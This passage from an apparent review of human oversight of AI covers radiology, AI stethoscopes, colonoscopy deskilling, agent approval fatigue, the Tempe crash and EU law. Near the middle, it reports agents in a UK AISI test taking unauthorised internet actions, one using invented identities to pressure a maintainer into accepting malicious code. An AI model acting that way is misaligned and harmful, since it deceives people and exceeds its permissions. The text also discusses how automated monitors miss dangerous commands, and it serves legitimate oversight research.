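Individual results also varied around the average, and 48% of radiologists did improve with the AI. In later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain, but people with a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. Radiologists differ as much in daily practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists using an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted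 nearly all.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists combine their own reading with the AI's so poorly, a hospital could give each case to either a radiologist or the AI. The usual method is deferral, in which the model decides cases where its confidence is above a set threshold and passes the rest to a person.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI for one finding, a cloudy area in the lungs. For each level of the AI's prediction, they chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who could see the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading cost $10 and the AI's was free.

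The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how bad it is to miss the finding. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take about 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division reduces the harm from errors and saves about $4.90 per case compared with having a radiologist read everything.

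This is a calculation from experimental data, and nobody has yet shown that a hospital would get the same result. Radiologists who know they receive only the cases that were difficult for the AI may read them differently.

Deferral also works only if the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans, passes 200 to a radiologist and decides the other 800 itself with an error rate of 1%, making 8 errors. The hospital then changes its scanner. The tool's confidence scores stay the same, so it still decides 800 scans itself, but its error rate on them rises to 5%. It now makes 40 errors, and no radiologist reviews those scans. Deferral therefore fails in the situation people usually cite as the reason for having a human expert.

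Language models have been poor at indicating when their answers might be wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models mostly gave confidence levels of 80–100%, whether or not their answers were right. Those models are now old, and a confidence level stated in words is different from the probability an image classifier calculates. But a hospital shouldn't assume that either will be reliable on unfamiliar cases.

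One protection is to have radiologists read a random sample of the cases the tool was confident about. In a sample of 200, an error rate of 1% would produce about 2 errors and a rate of 5% about 10. This check would reveal the problem with the new scanner, but only after some patients had received wrong results.

### A stethoscope that doctors seldom used

An accurate AI can also fail to help because people don't use it. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds. Its software then checks the recording for signs of heart failure, an irregular rhythm and valve disease.

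The researchers randomly assigned 205 British general practices, with over 1.5 million registered patients in total, either to receive the stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 6% lower in the practices with the stethoscopes, a difference that could be due to chance.

Clinicians decided when to use the tool, and they seldom used it. The 972 who did recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each over the year. Even if every examination was of a different patient, the examinations covered less than 2% of the patients registered at those practices.

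Imperial College London, whose researchers led the trial, gives a more hopeful account. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that patients examined with an AI stethoscope had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as those who weren't, and three times as many irregular heart rhythms detected. But doctors presumably used it on patients they already suspected of having heart problems, who would have had more diagnoses with an ordinary stethoscope too.

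The only randomised comparison is between all the practices that received the device and all those that didn't. It is also the comparison that matters to a health service deciding whether to buy the device. According to Medcalf, use declined in some practices because the device added steps to an appointment and didn't connect well with patients' electronic records. Low use is a plausible explanation for the result, but the trial can't show how many more cases regular use would have found.

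### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

Defenders of human oversight often have in mind a broader skill than reading an X-ray, such as a senior researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model.

The person or model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, the same one in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

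Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The human attempts were made by 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

The conditions suited the models, because every experiment quickly produced a clear score. On four of the problems, the researchers also ran a version that hid the scoring method from the older Opus 5.0. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in this comparison could see their scores.

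Experts were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. None of the final submissions, from models or experts, contained a truly new idea.

The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments, so the trial didn't test an expert and the AI working together. An expert working with Opus 5.5 might have done better than either alone, or might have slowed the model down.

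Models do much worse when they have to judge quality without a score to go by. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would match 50% of the time, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that. Every other model tested was within the range that guessing could produce.

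The models erred partly because they tended to reward proposals for answering the question that had prompted them, although they had been instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Models can also be too lenient. In *SoundnessBench*, a test of 12 models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals, the models approved 74% of the unsound ones.

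The gap between people and models on the safety proposals is less certain than it looks. No one has carried out the proposals to see which were better, so the test measures agreement with researchers rather than correctness. The 77% also comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

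The researchers hardly agreed when they first rated the proposals alone. Their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, though they had about six minutes for each proposal and might have agreed more often with more time. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs, counting only the judgements they felt strongly confident about. A lab that plans to have one expert approve its AI's research proposals should therefore first check how often a second expert would make the same choice.

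## Long-term observation and accident reports: how oversight weakens in use

Most experiments on reviewers last a few hours, but a hospital may use the same tool for years. A radiologist who checks 50 scans a day with a tool that errs on one in 1,000 will see an error about once a month. Between errors, they will approve about a thousand correct readings, some at the end of a long shift or with a queue waiting. They may also get less practice reading scans unaided, which can lead to deskilling (an expert's loss of skill after a system takes over the work).

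### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises her argument that operators lose skill and awareness as an automated system becomes more capable, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most.

Automation usually takes over the routine work and leaves people the emergencies. But the routine work was how they practised for the emergencies.

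Skill fades more slowly than awareness of what an automated system is doing. A pilot's skill at landing by hand may fade over months, but a pilot who stops monitoring the autopilot can lose track of what it is doing within minutes. Regular practice helps maintain skill but does little to maintain awareness.

### Why people miss rare errors

The vigilance decrement is people's tendency to detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. The low-prevalence effect is their tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and it can affect someone who has just started work. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

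Carelessness need not be the cause. Suppose a radiologist has a sensitivity, *d′*, of 3 and calls a scan abnormal when it looks suspicious enough. If a share *p* of scans contain a bleed, the threshold that produces the fewest errors overall is higher than the one for an even mix by

ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d′*

The best threshold misses about 7% of bleeds when half the scans contain one, but when only 1% do, the best threshold is stricter and misses about 51%. In 1,000 scans at the 1% rate, the stricter threshold gives about 1 false alarm and 5 missed bleeds, while the threshold chosen for the 50% rate would give 66 false alarms and at most 1 missed bleed.

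So a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will miss more of the rare errors, which is a bad result for a hospital that relies on the reviewer to catch them.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers.

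Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

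Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found an adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Every clinic had started using the AI, so no comparison group shows what would have happened anyway. Several other explanations are possible:

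- **Different patients:** Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people off their waiting lists. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and adenomas are much less common in people under 60. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remained.
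- **Regression to the mean:** the two clinics with the highest detection rates fell furthest, one of them from 39.7% to 27.6%. Some of that may be unusually good results returning to normal.
- **Less time:** nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

The results with the AI switched on also raise doubts. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier, even though randomised trials had found that such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the difference may have been chance. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that some trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors' unaided work had got worse.

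A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

| Doctors | Found something before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
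|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two countries' percentages are not directly comparable, because the Norwegian trial counted any polyp of at least 5 mm. Its estimate for experienced doctors ranges from a 24% fall in the odds of finding one to a 12% rise. The Polish fall was 31% after adjustment, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors. The result for inexperienced doctors is weaker evidence, since they were still learning and some did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

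Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days. Perhaps they had got used to its help and looked less carefully without it, a habit that would wear off once the AI was gone for good. (Mori worked on both studies.)

A Japanese hospital provides a test of that idea because it installed an AI in only half of its examination rooms. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues report that detection without the AI did not decline over three years. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time, which could hide a small loss.

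Deskilling from a few months of AI use is therefore possible but unproven. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of it among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. None of these colonoscopy studies can show what happens to doctors who train with an AI from the start and never learn to work without it.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents give people far more to approve than a colonoscopy tool does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked permission for each action by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

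According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A user who read every request properly would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who stops it. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one ordinary request changed into a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. That looks like a vigilance decrement, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

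An automated check, run by another model, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it caught. Adding the human reviewer to the automated check would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. The figures also don't include the number of harmless commands the check blocked, which is *f* in the break-even rule. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

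Experienced users give AI agents more control. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki.

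These users may be moving from in the loop to on the loop, approving less in advance and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that some users may just be changing a default they never liked. People who complete 750 sessions are also likely to be those who found the agent reliable. None of this shows whether they interrupt in time. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that agents act fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone notices.

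### Does overseeing agents wear people out?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the design of agents is largely to blame. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

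They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of good work and trains the next model on it, the model learns to produce more such summaries, which make it even easier for users to approve work without checking.

The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk rather than something they have observed. Their evidence that the wear is lasting is also thin. It includes developers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise while it works. The reply explains well why the job is difficult,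 but it doesn't show that the job damages people's skills. The Norwegian and Japanese results give the objection some support.

Their remedies fall into six groups, and the evidence for them varies:

| Remedy | Example | Evidence from studies of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record a judgement before seeing the agent's | Little or no benefit in the heart-sound and mammography experiments |
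| Decision design | Review related changes as one batch | Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans but 3% of single requests |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches | Reveals inattention, as in Anthropic's test |
| Training and exercises | Do the task regularly without AI | Pilots do this, but it is unclear how quickly doctors lose skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session |
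| Role design | Choose a reviewer who gains nothing from approval | Professionals paid for applicants' performance still favoured men when the AI did |

The figures on whole plans are encouraging but indirect, because people often reject a plan when they want something different, not because it is dangerous. Still, they seem to engage more when asked about something they can judge.

Planting errors has the strongest case in theory, because it addresses the rarity of real ones. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a proper check costs the reviewer £1 of effort, and a reviewer who lets an error through loses the fee. Skipping the check saves £1 and risks the fee only when the output is wrong. The fee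 must therefore be at least

£1 / error rate

The fee needed is £20 if the AI errs 5% of the time and £1,000 if it errs 0.1% of the time. If the employer plants errors in 5% of the outputs, and the reviewer also loses the fee for missing one of these, about £20 is enough again.

Planted errors can also be used to estimate how often a reviewer catches mistakes. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 50 has a true catch rate between about 26% and 55%. But planted errors that look different from the AI's own mistakes would measure the wrong skill, and reviewers who know they are being scored may start hunting for planted errors instead of real ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

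The World Economic Forum goes further, proposing that oversight rules require overseers to show they can override the system and to practise regularly without it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how both the car and the driver failed.

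The car had been in self-driving mode for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). Some details of the software's behaviour in this timeline come from *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected the woman, roughly 110 metres away |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its label for her and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it didn't predict that she would enter the car's path |
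| 1.5 | It planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 | The driver looked up at the road |
| About 0.2 | The car alerted the driver that it was slowing down |
| 0.02 | The driver began to steer |

Uber's test car hit a pedestrian at 39 mph. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber had not programmed the software to react to jaywalkers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The software's operating domain therefore left out something people do every day on public roads, where Uber was testing the car.

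Uber had also disabled the system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking. The design relied on the driver to prevent a crash. But an alert 0.2 seconds before impact leaves no time to react, so the driver could do this only by watching the road throughout.

The driver was looking down towards a phone. Fortune (2019) reports that the phone was playing a video, and that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her less hard. It called the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. It found that neither fatigue nor inexperience was a factor.

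Uber's safety plan relied on a backup driver to catch what the software missed. Suppose the software mishandles one hazard in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, both will fail once in 100,000 hazards. But if the driver has come to trust the car and looks away half the time, both will fail about once in 2,000. The driver is still in the seat but now catches only about half of the software's errors, down from 99%.

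Remote assistance like Waymo's wouldn't have helped in the Tempe crash, because the car has to send a request for it and the software didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Who takes the blame

In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher formerly at Data & Society, used the term "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

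The Tempe driver fits this description only in part. The driver could have watched the road and braked, and the NTSB named the failure to do so as the probable cause. But Uber had disabled the emergency braking and left one person alone in the car to do a monotonous job. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

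A hospital can create the same arrangement by giving a radiologist 20 seconds per scan and naming them responsible for every diagnosis. It can then blame them for missing a bleed they had little chance of finding, so the radiologist's signature protects the hospital and the vendor more than the patient.

### A maintainer who refused

Human review sometimes works, even against an agent that is trying to get past it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times, using several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

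In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, so the test provides little evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided through human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

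The maintainer had three advantages over someone clicking through permission requests. The code came from strangers, so the maintainer had reason to be suspicious. Reviewing proposed changes was the maintainer's job rather than an interruption to other work. The maintainer also had no task that depended on approving this change, the separation of roles that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend.

The institute's own oversight was slower. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, when nobody was watching the runs as they happened. Staff discovered it on 28 July, after general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic, and contained it within about an hour.

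### Counting the failures nobody reports

Accident reports show well how failures combine. The Tempe investigation found both the disabled factory-fitted braking and the driver's phone use, whereas a study of driver attention or software alone would have missed one of them. It also identified several points at which a different decision might have prevented the death. Uber later made the factory-fitted braking available again during self-driving, and told investigators that its new software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

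Accident reports can't show how often reviewers fail, because successful interventions rarely lead to an investigation. Suppose safety drivers face 1,000 dangerous situations and prevent a crash in 990. Investigators will write ten reports, and the driver will have failed in every one. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that safety drivers are useless, even though they prevented 99% of the crashes.

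The open-source case has the opposite bias. It came to light when oversight succeeded, and one maintainer's refusal doesn't show how many others would have accepted the code. To estimate that, researchers would also need to count the attempts that got through, including the unnoticed ones.

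## Law and assurance practice: what has to be shown about a human reviewer

Accident investigators examine a reviewer's performance after something has gone wrong, but a hospital that wants to use an AI tool that detects bleeds has to judge beforehand whether its radiologists will catch enough of the tool's mistakes. European law lists what those radiologists must be able to do, and safety engineers have methods for arguing that a system is safe enough to use, but neither directly requires evidence of what share of errors a reviewer catches.

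### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI for purposes such as education and credit scoring (Annex III), and AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (Annex I).

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee it must be able to:

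- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs of malfunction
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button

Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. Faulty advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even after their AI course.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border forces. Suppose each person rejects 60% of false matches and 3% of true ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of false matches get past both, compared with 40% for one person. Together, they also reject nearly 6% of true matches. But two people looking at the same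 pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the second check probably helps less than this.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital would have to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them properly. It would also have to monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a risk.

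None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards were late. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, calls the delay the most consequential amendment.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore keep using a bleed detector released in 2027 that never meets Article 14, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change its design. This could discourage vendors from improving old tools.

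The Act provides for fines, and the Commission has to issue guidelines on applying both articles, but neither article sets a minimum rate for catching errors or requires anyone to measure that rate. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, is therefore partly right to complain that nobody says how to carry out the oversight duty or enforce it.

### Who has to deal with automation bias

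Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the deployer controls many of the causes, including workload and working conditions. For example, the vendor of a radiology tool can redesign the screen but can't give radiologists more time per scan.

They argue that deployers should therefore share the duty wherever the causes are under their control. They also say a vendor could not comply just by putting a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Both readings are plausible, but no court can test them until the duty applies.

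Proving a breach would be difficult. If a radiologist approves an AI reading that misses a bleed, automation bias may be to blame, or the radiologist might have missed the bleed without the AI too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check time stamps for signs that a reviewer wasn't paying attention.

Sometimes the right decision is unclear. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which would fail a vendor's fairness rule that sets the minimum at 80%. But European discrimination law depends more on context than on fixed thresholds, so a reviewer who accepts the tool's choices hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

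A deployer can also comply with the AI Act and still break data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the lender's decision depended decisively on it, even though a person at the lender formally had the final say.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on all high-risk systems.

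### Does a reviewer make a flawed system acceptable?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, concludes from the research that people can't reliably do what the 41 policies ask of them, and that requiring oversight therefore makes flawed systems look safe enough to use.

Green gives the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police acted on a false match from a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, where people take the blame for a system's failure. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility, because they chose to put the system into use.

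In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score can never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it.

Green also describes official guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the system too often. This is a bad test of oversight. If a tool errs on 1% of scans and radiologists override it on 10%, at least nine in ten of their overrides are wrong.

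Instead of such rules, Green proposes requiring an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification and could reject it.

Green's view of reviewers is too pessimistic for some settings. The child-protection workers in Pennsylvania rejected faulty scores with the help of facts the tool lacked. Green's proposal could also block useful tools. Patients can gain from a tool even if the radiologist's review makes its results worse, so evidence that a radiologist with the tool does better than one without it should be enough to adopt it.

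Defenders of human oversight reply that without a human reviewer, nobody could hear a challenge to a decision. Green, who does not want governments to rely on algorithms alone, shares part of this concern and notes that people often get no notice of automated decisions and no real chance to contest them.

Hearing a challenge is a different job from approving every output. Someone refused a benefit needs an official who can listen to their side and reverse the decision. That official has a specific complaint to examine and often new facts, which a reviewer approving hundreds of outputs doesn't have. Appeals can't fully replace checking, though, because a patient whose bleed went unnoticed doesn't know there is anything to contest.

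### Safety cases

Safety engineers already do some of what Green recommends, since they have to justify a system before anyone uses it. They write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulations and standards require safety cases in several industries, including nuclear power and air traffic control.

The argument breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. A hospital might claim that its bleed detector is safe for adult emergency patients. It might support this by claiming that the tool misses at most 5% of bleeds and that radiologists catch at least half of the missed bleeds, leaving no more than 2.5% undetected. The case also states its assumptions, such as the make of scanner. If an assumption stops being true, the argument no longer supports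 the claim.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Their main example is a car that has to recognise stop signs:

| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out what the system's safety requires of the component | Detect a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres |
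| 2. Requirements | Turns this into targets for the model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Checks that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Remove German signs not found on British roads and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and records the reasons for each choice | Pick the best trade-off between missed signs and false ones |
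| 5. Verification | Tests the model on difficult data that the developers haven't used | Find how much fog makes the model miss its target |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model in the real system and monitors it | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which runs a compressed version |

A target for the model makes sense only in the context of the whole car. The example also limits false detections to less than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, a model that barely met this limit could falsely detect a stop sign about every three seconds. The car must therefore combine evidence from several frames before it brakes.

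### Where expert judgement enters

AMLAS relies on experts throughout, but mostly before the system is in use. The method explicitly assumes that an earlier safety analysis has identified the right requirements, and later tests of the model cannot make up for a hazard that the analysis missed. When a team applied AMLAS to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, a new hazard appeared only after clinical use began. The tool could correctly detect cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue.

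Experts also define the operating domain. For the stop signs, they chose six features: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to it. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. At 100 images per combination, the dataset would need 172,800 images, and some combinations are very rare on real roads. Experts therefore have to judge which gaps in the data matter and whether synthetic images can fill them.

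Finally, somebody has to accept the remaining risk. Paterson and colleagues suggest deciding how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful and competent driver. Choosing that limit is a value judgement, though test results can show whether the car meets it.

Experts have more time for these judgements than a radiologist has for a scan, and colleagues can challenge their conclusions. But experts rarely get the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. An engineer who leaves a hazard off the list may not find out until an accident years later, or may never find out.

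AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say it needs adapting for other kinds. It also covers the model, not the person who checks it, so a hospital that relies on radiologists to check the model's output needs separate evidence about them.

### What the nuclear study adds

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains why testing a model leaves so much uncertainty. Engineers normally specify what a system should do and trace each requirement to the part that meets it. In machine learning, the training data take the place of the specification, and nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of the model.

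This makes errors hard to fix. If a model misses small bleeds, the developer has to change the data or the algorithm and retrain, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining can alter the output for any scan, including those the model used to get right.

Adelard concludes that AI components can currently match the reliability of conventional software only in the simplest applications. A nuclear operator might still be able to justify using an AI component if its benefits outweigh the risks it adds and the operator has reduced those risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

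Human supervision is one way to reduce them, but Adelard warns that adding a person is "not necessarily sufficient". The person has to recognise when to step in and then reach a safe state. An AI that is working well can make this harder, because it may solve a problem in an unfamiliar way that looks like a fault. Human-error specialists also can't analyse the supervisor's job in their usual way, because their methods need a detailed description of how the system behaves.

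Designers can make some systems fail safely. Adelard gives the example of a facial recognition system that controls access to a site and refuses entry when a match is uncertain. A bleed detector has no equally safe option, since missed bleeds and false alarms can both harm patients.

### Whose operating domain?

AMLAS describes the operating domain in terms such as fog and glare. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that a model processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions that are difficult for it may not match any human description. Their example is an object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus, and an expert listing driving hazards would be unlikely to think of street art.

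The Camelyon17 tests support this objection. All ten versions of the network would have had the same written operating domain, but their accuracy at the unfamiliar hospital differed widely.

Ryan and McDermid suggest probing each trained model to find out where it works, then designing monitors and safeguards for the cases where it doesn't. They say they don't know how feasible this is. Someone would also have to translate the results into terms that staff can use. A radiologist can tell that a patient is a child, but not that an image is unlike anything the model has learned to handle. Descriptions in human terms, such as a patient's age, are still necessary for deciding where to use a tool, but they are not enough to show that it works there.

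### Planting known errors

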